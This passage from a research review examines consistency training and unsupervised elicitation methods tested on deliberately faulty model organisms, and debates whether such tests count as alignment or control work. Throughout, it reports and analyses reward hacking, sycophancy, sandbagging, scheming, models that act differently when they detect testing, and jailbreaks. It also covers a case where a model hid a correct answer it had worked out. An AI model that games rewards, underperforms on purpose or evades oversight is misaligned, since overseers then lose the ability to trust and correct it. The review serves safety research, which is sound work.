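Reward hacking fell in 70% of these control runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. The label-generating methods achieved roughly the same results. Diverse decoding was the clear exception because it reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control did on the same models and seeds. For most of the other methods, training the model on its own output seems to account for much of the improvement.

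The control lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points on average, while four of the five label-generating methods raised it by between 4 and 8 points. The researchers conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the increase, but the evidence is thin. Only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in the matched comparisons, and sycophancy fell in 30% of the control runs, hardly more than the 25% for the label-generating methods. Most of those methods also sampled replies at random, whereas the control did not, and this could account for some of the difference. Self-refinement is some evidence against that explanation, because it raised sycophancy by 7.8 points even though, like the control, it starts from a draft made of the most probable tokens.

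Selecting replies for consistency can still affect behaviour in ways that the flat curves would not show. A sycophantic model probably agrees with the user whether its answer is plain, step-by-step or structured, so the multi-view filter keeps those replies. If the model's honest corrections vary more across these formats, the filter removes more of them.

The researchers' main explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. They define its size with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model cheats in 40% of its replies but only 10% of its pseudo-labels cheat. Counting just these two kinds of reply, the divergence is:

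0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.23

If 70% of the pseudo-labels showed cheating, the divergence would be about 0.18. It is positive in both cases, although training on the pseudo-labels would probably reduce cheating in one and increase it in the other. We therefore can't tell from the size of a shift whether a fault will get better or worse. The argument for this explanation also relies largely on ruling out selection, and the researchers accept that there is still no full causal account.

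### Brittle and stable faults

To explain why consistency training removes or strengthens a fault, Africa and Mani distinguish between brittle faults, which vary when the prompt or sampling changes, and stable ones. Reward hacks took many forms, such as repeating the same question to raise a count or trying to guess the test cases. Nearly all the sycophantic replies followed one template of praise and confirmation. On the same prompts, the pseudo-labels of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

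The smaller models initially cheated 76% of the time and were sycophantic 78% of the time, so how common each fault was at the start doesn't explain the difference. Stability might explain it. Suppose 76% of a model's replies are hacks, split equally among six kinds, and the other 24% are honest replies that closely resemble each other. Each kind of hack then makes up less than 13% of replies, so honest replies are the most common kind. A method that favours the most typical reply would make this model more honest, but it would increase cheating if all the hacks were alike.

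However, the measurement behind this account is indirect, because it compares two different models, whereas stability is about how one model responds to changes in its prompt. Some of the tenfold difference may also come from the tasks, since the sycophancy data consisted entirely of questions about greatest common divisors and the reward-hacking data was more varied.

In the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking did not fall in any of the ten label-generating runs and rose by 23 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by 22 points on average. The researchers suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the fault stable. The results fit their account, but they ran only one seed for each of two models, and the explanation is less convincing if nobody measured coherence before seeing the result. Developers may find that a method that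 reduced a fault in a small model strengthens it in a large one.

Sycophancy remained a problem when a separately trained reward model chose among the faulty model's replies. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

### When the starting model usually behaves well

To reduce sycophancy, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied bias-augmented and activation consistency training to ordinary chat models from Google in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user.

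| Model | Before | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by less than 3 points in every case, so these models were not damaged in the way the model organisms may have been. To check that activations were a sensible target, the researchers had first copied a model's activations from the clean prompt into its processing of the wrapped one. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggestion from 49% to 86%.

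They also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Bias-augmented training cut the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, and activation training cut it to 52.2%. But on a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, bias-augmented training also cut the share the model answered from 98% to 73%.

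Both methods teach a model to treat a wrapped prompt as it treats a clean one. Perfect training would therefore make misbehaviour equally common on the two, and whether that is an improvement depends on the clean prompts. Here are two invented cases:

| Starting model | Misbehaviour on clean prompts | On wrapped prompts, before | On wrapped prompts, after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually sound | 5% | 30% | 5% |
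| Faulty throughout | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods rely on the model behaving well on clean prompts and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. To avoid this, they filtered their data, and for the jailbreak experiments they kept only examples in which the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the disguised version. Such a filter only works if someone can recognise the right response. That is easy when the request is for help building a bomb, but on questions that people can't answer, nobody could tell which answers to clean prompts were safe to copy.

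Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, improved on the training procedure while making the same assumption. In bias-augmented training, the model learns to reproduce fixed answers collected in advance. In their version, it writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which gets the clean prompt, assesses each token of that answer. The training signal for a token is:

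log(probability from the model in training, wrapped prompt) − log(probability from the frozen copy, clean prompt)

If the user's remark raises the probability of the wrong answer "C" from 0.1 to 0.6, the signal is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. Because the model writes new answers throughout training, the frozen copy corrects the model's current mistakes.

Across three models, this reduced the rate at which they adopted users' wrong answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for fine-tuning on fixed answers. It also largely avoided the loss of ability that fixed answers sometimes caused, which in one case reached 28 points on a mathematics test. The method also got models to mention relevant safety facts without being asked, but people had to supply those facts, which were put in the frozen copy's prompt and left out of the prompt for the model in training.

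Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting model. Their model organisms were already sycophantic, so, they say, the replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. A comparison within their study supports this explanation. With the label-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in organisms made from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 0.2 points in those made from its chat version. The chat version's earlier training on human feedback seems to have protected it even after the researchers made it sycophantic.

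Their explanation is less satisfying for bias-augmented and activation training. In the paper's own example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without proposing an answer, so it is unclear what a sycophantic model would agree with. The damage to the models' general abilities might explain the increase instead. In any case, it is sensible to deal with stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards, as the researchers advise.

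### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning can also use a model's agreement with itself as the reward. In the usual version, the model answers a question several times, and every reply with the most common answer earns a reward of 1. If five of nine replies to the baker problem give 12, three give 16 and one gives 14, the five replies with 12 earn the reward, even though the correct answer is 16. The researchers then update the model and repeat the vote with its new replies. Other versions reward confidence, for example by giving more reward when the model assigns a high probability to its own words.

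*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives the condition under which voting should help, which is that the majority answer must continue to be better than a typical single answer as training proceeds. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's replies are independent:

| Chance that one reply is right | Chance that the majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
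| 40% | 27% |

Voting improves the model's answers in the top row and worsens them in the bottom row. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, as in the bottom row, or a small sample may produce the wrong majority by chance, as happens 27% of the time in the top row. Taking more samples reduces chance errors, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, it makes the majority more likely to be wrong too.

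Training then strengthens whichever answer the vote favours. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards based on confidence. It argues that all rewards derived from the model's own votes or probabilities strengthen its initial preferences, which helps only if the model tends to be confident when it is right.

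In their experiments, performance rose at first and later collapsed with every such method. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, not the details of the method. They propose using this timing as a quick measure of how well a model would respond to reinforcement learning in general. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong, so a wrong vote does not always do lasting harm.

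*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of collapse. After 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward, the small model Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. Asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams in its reasoning and then answered 0. Because all its replies ended in 0, they all matched the majority and earned the full reward. The model still had the knowledge that elicitation is supposed to bring out, but training had taught it not to report that knowledge.

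The failure resembles what happens when ICM without consistency rules gives every example the same label, and researchers have tried similar remedies. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that compares votes on a question with votes on a rephrased version. Its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of plain majority voting dropped sharply. Rephrasing should help against answers that depend on the wording, but it seems less likely to help with mistakes the model makes however the question is worded, such as a widespread misconception.

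*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a corrupted consensus can reinforce mistakes. Voting can also strengthen other behaviour. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the training questions included jailbreak prompts, models that mostly refused became safer and models that mostly complied became more harmful, though the improvement in safety was the stronger effect.

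In these results, as in those on planted faults, the starting model largely determines the outcome. They do not establish when training without labels will work, a question that *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls unsettled. The paper notes that some reported gains may come from contaminated test data or appear even with spurious rewards.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from outside the model's own preferences, particularly for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In an early test, one such method kept improving without the usual collapse. However, unsupervised elicitation is less necessary for tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably.

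### Would ICM or CCS strengthen a fault?

Africa and Mani tested seven methods, but not ICM or CCS. CCS can't entrench a fault in the model because it trains only a probe and doesn't change the model's weights.

ICM is closer to the label-generating methods, at least when researchers fine-tune the model on its labels. Suppose a sycophantic model labelled conversations in which users propose greatest common divisors, and marked every proposal as correct. The labels would be easy to predict from each other, and fine-tuning would reinforce them. ICM's consistency rules would expose the error only if the dataset contained conflicting proposals. ICM might do better because it asks the model to judge whether a claim is true rather than reply to a user, and a model that is sycophantic in conversation may still judge the claim correctly. However, researchers have mostly used ICM with pretrained models,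 which lack the protection against sycophancy that training on human feedback seemed to give.

The experiments also did not include scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers so that it can pursue them. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, which by their account would make it a stable fault that consistency training is more likely to strengthen. But the sycophantic organisms learned their fault from only about 20 short examples, and a scheming model could behave quite differently from one that had picked up a habit. For instance, it might write faultless pseudo-labels because it had worked out that developers would train on them.

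## Is this testing alignment work or control work?

In alignment work, researchers try to make an AI system want, or at least do, the right thing. In control work, they try to keep outcomes acceptable even if the system is working against its overseers. A bank that screens cashiers for honesty is doing something like alignment, and one that requires two signatures for a large withdrawal is doing something like control. Unsupervised elicitation is hard to place because its goal, truthful answers, belongs to alignment, but researchers often test it on models they have deliberately made untruthful, which is closer to how people think in control.

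### Where researchers draw the line

According to CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a think tank at Georgetown University, alignment should keep AI agents from attempting undesirable behaviour, and control should keep them from succeeding if they attempt it anyway. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* makes nearly the same distinction with its two research goals, which are to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and to prevent systems from carrying out any they may attempt.

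*ControlConf 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's overview of a conference it ran with the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes control as reducing the risk from misalignment that has already arisen. Control researchers make the pessimistic assumption that a model is actively trying to defeat a safeguard, and ask whether the safeguard would still work. The answer depends on the model's capabilities rather than its goals, and FAR.AI considers capabilities easier to determine by experiment. Nobody has a reliable measure of a model's honesty, but researchers can have a model try its hardest to beat a safeguard and count how often it succeeds.

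FAR.AI also points out that "control" can refer either to this way of assessing risk or to the techniques that might pass the assessment. ICM is not a typical control technique, since it doesn't restrict or monitor what a model does, but researchers could still assess it the way they assess control techniques.

### The case for calling it alignment

Training on ICM's labels is supposed to change the model so that it answers truthfully, which is an alignment goal. Wen and colleagues discuss their method under the heading "Unsupervised elicitation as an alignment method", and explain how it could extend constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles:

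1. People write the principles.
2. For each principle, ICM labels which of two replies follows it better.
3. Developers train a reward model on those labels, then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant.
4. People check that the model interprets the principles as they intended, perhaps with help from other models.

In this scheme, people decide what the assistant should aim for, and ICM helps to train it accordingly.

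The misleading datasets also involve no deliberate deception. The professor's opinions on the maths problems were random, and the model had no incentive to favour a particular outcome. Canavan and colleagues state that their work does not address scheming AIs that might interfere with elicitation on purpose.

An experiment can also plant a fault in a model without being control work. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* recommends building deliberately misaligned models to test whether alignment methods can train the misbehaviour away. It says these models should be as varied as possible, and suggests making them through prompts, changes to activations, reinforcement learning or corrupted training data. AISI's website accordingly lists the study by Africa and Mani under "Alignment".

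CCS is harder to classify because it doesn't change the model. A model that lies will still lie after a probe reveals the truth. Developers could use the probe's scores as a reward in training, which would be alignment work, or use them to flag suspicious answers from a model they don't trust, which would be control work. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned with detecting AI systems that break the law unnoticed, which is control work, and their dataset of shell commands also came from a control project.

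### The case for calling it control

Many of the tests start with something already wrong and check whether the result is still acceptable. Wen and colleagues call their run with eight wrong starting labels a "worst-case initialization". Studies of sandbagging assume a model that underperforms on purpose. AISI's research agenda lists sandbagging under the prevention of research sabotage, alongside better monitoring of untrusted models, a standard control topic.

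"Worst case" can mean the unluckiest draw or the most damaging choice an opponent could make. Wen and colleagues tested an unlucky draw. An opponent might not choose labels that are all wrong. Eight labels that follow a professor's opinion, four of them correct, could conceivably do more harm, because the pattern would be easy for the model to continue. In the published results, nobody has looked for the most damaging set.

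A guarantee against every possible bad case would also have to cover contradictions that ICM doesn't check for. Its rules compare two labels at a time. Suppose the model labels all three of these claims "true":

- Reply A is better than reply B.
- Reply B is better than reply C.
- Reply C is better than reply A.

Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three. In a ring of ten such claims, any nine can be true together, so even checking nine at a time would miss the contradiction. AISI lists it as an open question whether, in practice, consistency within sets of some fixed size is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent. Rare contradictions may be acceptable in everyday use, but a worst-case guarantee can't rely on their being rare.

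However, the demand for guarantees is a weak reason to call the work control, because alignment researchers want them too. In 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund, with other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. On the fund's website, UK AISI quotes two of its advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, in support of provable guarantees of alignment. UK AISI's alignment team has also made "asymptotic guarantees" one of its first interests. These are, roughly, guarantees about where training ends up if it goes on for long enough.

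Alignment research therefore also involves bad starting points and a wish for guarantees, the two features that seemed to make these tests control work. The remaining difference between alignment and control work is whether something in the test responds to the method and tries to defeat it.

### Oversight research with a borrowed test

AISI calls consistency training, in which it includes ICM, "unsupervised scalable oversight". It defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's good behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge it. Some proposed solutions have models debate each other, and others, such as ICM, use an objective that needs no labels. The AISI alignment team's initial focus is using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems (Hilton, 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*), so the institute treats this research as part of alignment.

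The word "oversight" doesn't settle whether this testing is alignment or control work, because UK AISI also uses it when discussing control. When AISI announced the fund, it described control as a separate field and listed the use of "oversight models" among that field's practical techniques. In the sabotage section of its research agenda, AISI also asks for oversight methods that would survive deliberate subversion by the models they oversee, and it expects researchers to test these methods with "control-style adversarial analysis".

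That part of the agenda has a narrower definition of scalable oversight, in which a less capable model provides the training signal for a more powerful one. ICM does not meet this definition in the way Wen and colleagues ran it, because the model labels its own training data. If that model were the opponent, it would be writing the labels, and only the task description and the consistency rules would come from outside. ICM would fit the definition if a smaller model that developers trust did the labelling.

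On this view, the goal comes from alignment and the method of testing comes from control. This seems to be the most accurate description of what AISI is asking for. But the tests of ICM, CCS and consistency training have so far used only part of control's method. They include misleading data or bad starting points, but no adversary that actively tries to make the technique fail.

AISI asks whether ICM can train away a misaligned initialisation, and also whether it could help to "separate misaligned from aligned optima". An optimum is a state that further training would not change, and a thoroughly sycophantic model may already be in one. A method could correct many partly faulty models and still be unable to tell a thoroughly faulty one from a sound one.

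### Four cases

We can sort the tests by whether there is an adversary, what each test assumes about the model, and what passing it would entitle developers to do.

| Case | Is there an adversary? | What the test assumes about the model | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading data | No | It is sound, but may find other features more salient than truth | Using the method on data with similar distractions |
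| Wrong starting labels | No, only bad luck | It is sound and can correct the labels | Using random starting labels on similar tasks |
| Implanted fault | Only the researchers, before the test starts | It is faulty, but does nothing to protect the fault | Using the method against that kind of fault |
| Deliberate resistance to training | Yes, the model | It acts to keep its aims or hide what it knows | Relying on the method against models no more capable than the one tested |

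Misleading data is an alignment problem. The model has no motive to deceive anyone, and the difficulty is telling the model, or the probe, which feature people want. Someone could tamper with a dataset on purpose, but that adversary would be human, and the defence would be ordinary data security more than control of the model.

Tests with wrong starting labels belong in the same category, if they need a category at all. They measure how well a search algorithm recovers from a bad start, and an ordinary pretrained model isn't an adversary that needs controlling.

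Tests on a model with an implanted fault are hard to classify. The model behaves badly, but it doesn't react to the training meant to correct it. The sycophantic models confirm wrong answers out of something like habit, and do nothing to preserve that habit when researchers train them on new data. The same is true of password-locked models. The third view fits this case best, because these tests study an alignment method but borrow their starting point from control.

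A model that deliberately resists training needs a control test. AISI's agenda proposes building such models, which it calls "malign initialisations", to find out how much training it takes to remove scheming behaviour. The average result over many ordinary runs would be a poor guide to how such a model responds, because its response depends on what it detects about the method.

Sandbagging is an implanted fault if the model underperforms because its prompt tells it to, and adversarial if the model underperforms so that training won't change it. The sandbagging models whose performance was restored were of the first kind. One experiment came close to the boundary between the two, because the remedy worked much less well when the model could tell training from later use, but as far as anyone knows, that model had no aims of its own to protect.

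FAR.AI reports on work by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research about a milder kind of adversary, "fitness seekers", which are AIs that mostly care about scoring well on the current task. One danger is that they do sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check, which are the tasks unsupervised elicitation is for. Such a model would have a reason to give whatever labels score best under ICM, true or not, even though it isn't plotting against its developers.

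### The case nobody has tested

The published tests of ICM, CCS and consistency training cover the first three cases but not the fourth. Neither Canavan and colleagues nor Africa and Mani included scheming models. Test models that deliberately hold back and resist elicitation now exist. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tried a range of elicitation methods on theirs, but not ICM, CCS or consistency training.

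Researchers can't fill the gap by extrapolating from implanted faults. If a method removes sycophancy from most models that have it, a better version will probably remove it from more of them. But AISI warns that proving every model with the highest possible training score is safe would not be enough if the model deliberately avoids giving its best answers in training, because training might then never produce a model with that score.

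AISI also treats deceptive alignment as an open problem. A deceptively aligned model can tell training and testing from real use, and complies with its training only selectively. The institute wants to know what determines whether training succeeds on such models, and asks for test models that linear probes can't easily detect. Because CCS trains a linear probe, these test models would be a harder test for it than the quirky models were.

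How much this matters today is debatable. FAR.AI reports near-agreement among the conference's main speakers that most of the risk lies in the future, and says that today's misbehaviour is mostly not motivated by scheming. If so, misleading data and accidental faults are more pressing, and it makes sense that researchers tested them first. But FAR.AI adds that work on current risks doesn't carry over cleanly to the situations that control researchers are preparing for. This problem is worse for unsupervised elicitation, because people will need it most for models that can do things people can't check, and those models are also the most likely to be able to resist it.

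### What the label changes

Whether this testing is called alignment or control work affects which results matter. Suppose a method brings nine of ten faulty models up to 95% accuracy and leaves the tenth at 40%. The average is 89.5%, and an alignment researcher could reasonably report this as a success and then study the exception. A control researcher would focus on the 40%, because the model in use might be like the tenth. Similarly, consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs, which is interesting as an alignment result but means that it fails as a safeguard more than a third of the time.

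Adding more test questions also helps less if there is an adversary. A method that fails on 1% of tasks would get through 300 random tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 successes, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided future tasks resemble the tested ones. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, that condition might not hold, and even 3,000 successes would not justify the conclusion.

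Control researchers can instead have a strong opponent look for failures, but how much a pass shows then depends on how capable the opponent is. CSET notes that current control evaluations rely on human-level attackers, which makes it hard to know when a safeguard will stop working against more advanced models. Alignment results can also go out of date, and Africa and Mani advise developers to repeat their evaluations at the model size they intend to deploy.

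AISI's alignment team organises its research around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some purpose. The team breaks each proposal into claims, arguments and evidence, and marks the gaps for later research. In a safety case, good results on misleading data could support the claim that a method's labels are accurate if the model is not interfering. Someone would still have to show that the model isn't interfering, or that any interference would fail. Calling the results on misleading data "control" would hide the fact that this step is missing.

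The label has mattered less for funding than one might expect, at least in Britain. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. Despite the fund's name, projects could address either of AISI's two goals, so a proposal to test ICM on a resisting model would have been as eligible as one to test it on misleading data. Applications are closed, and AISI doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

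In the United States, the wording could matter more. CSET quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as recommending a government programme to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", a list that does not include alignment. A team working on CCS could apply under interpretability, since a probe reads a model's internal state, and a team testing methods on misleading data could make a case for robustness. To call its work control, either team would need to add a model that tries to make the method fail.
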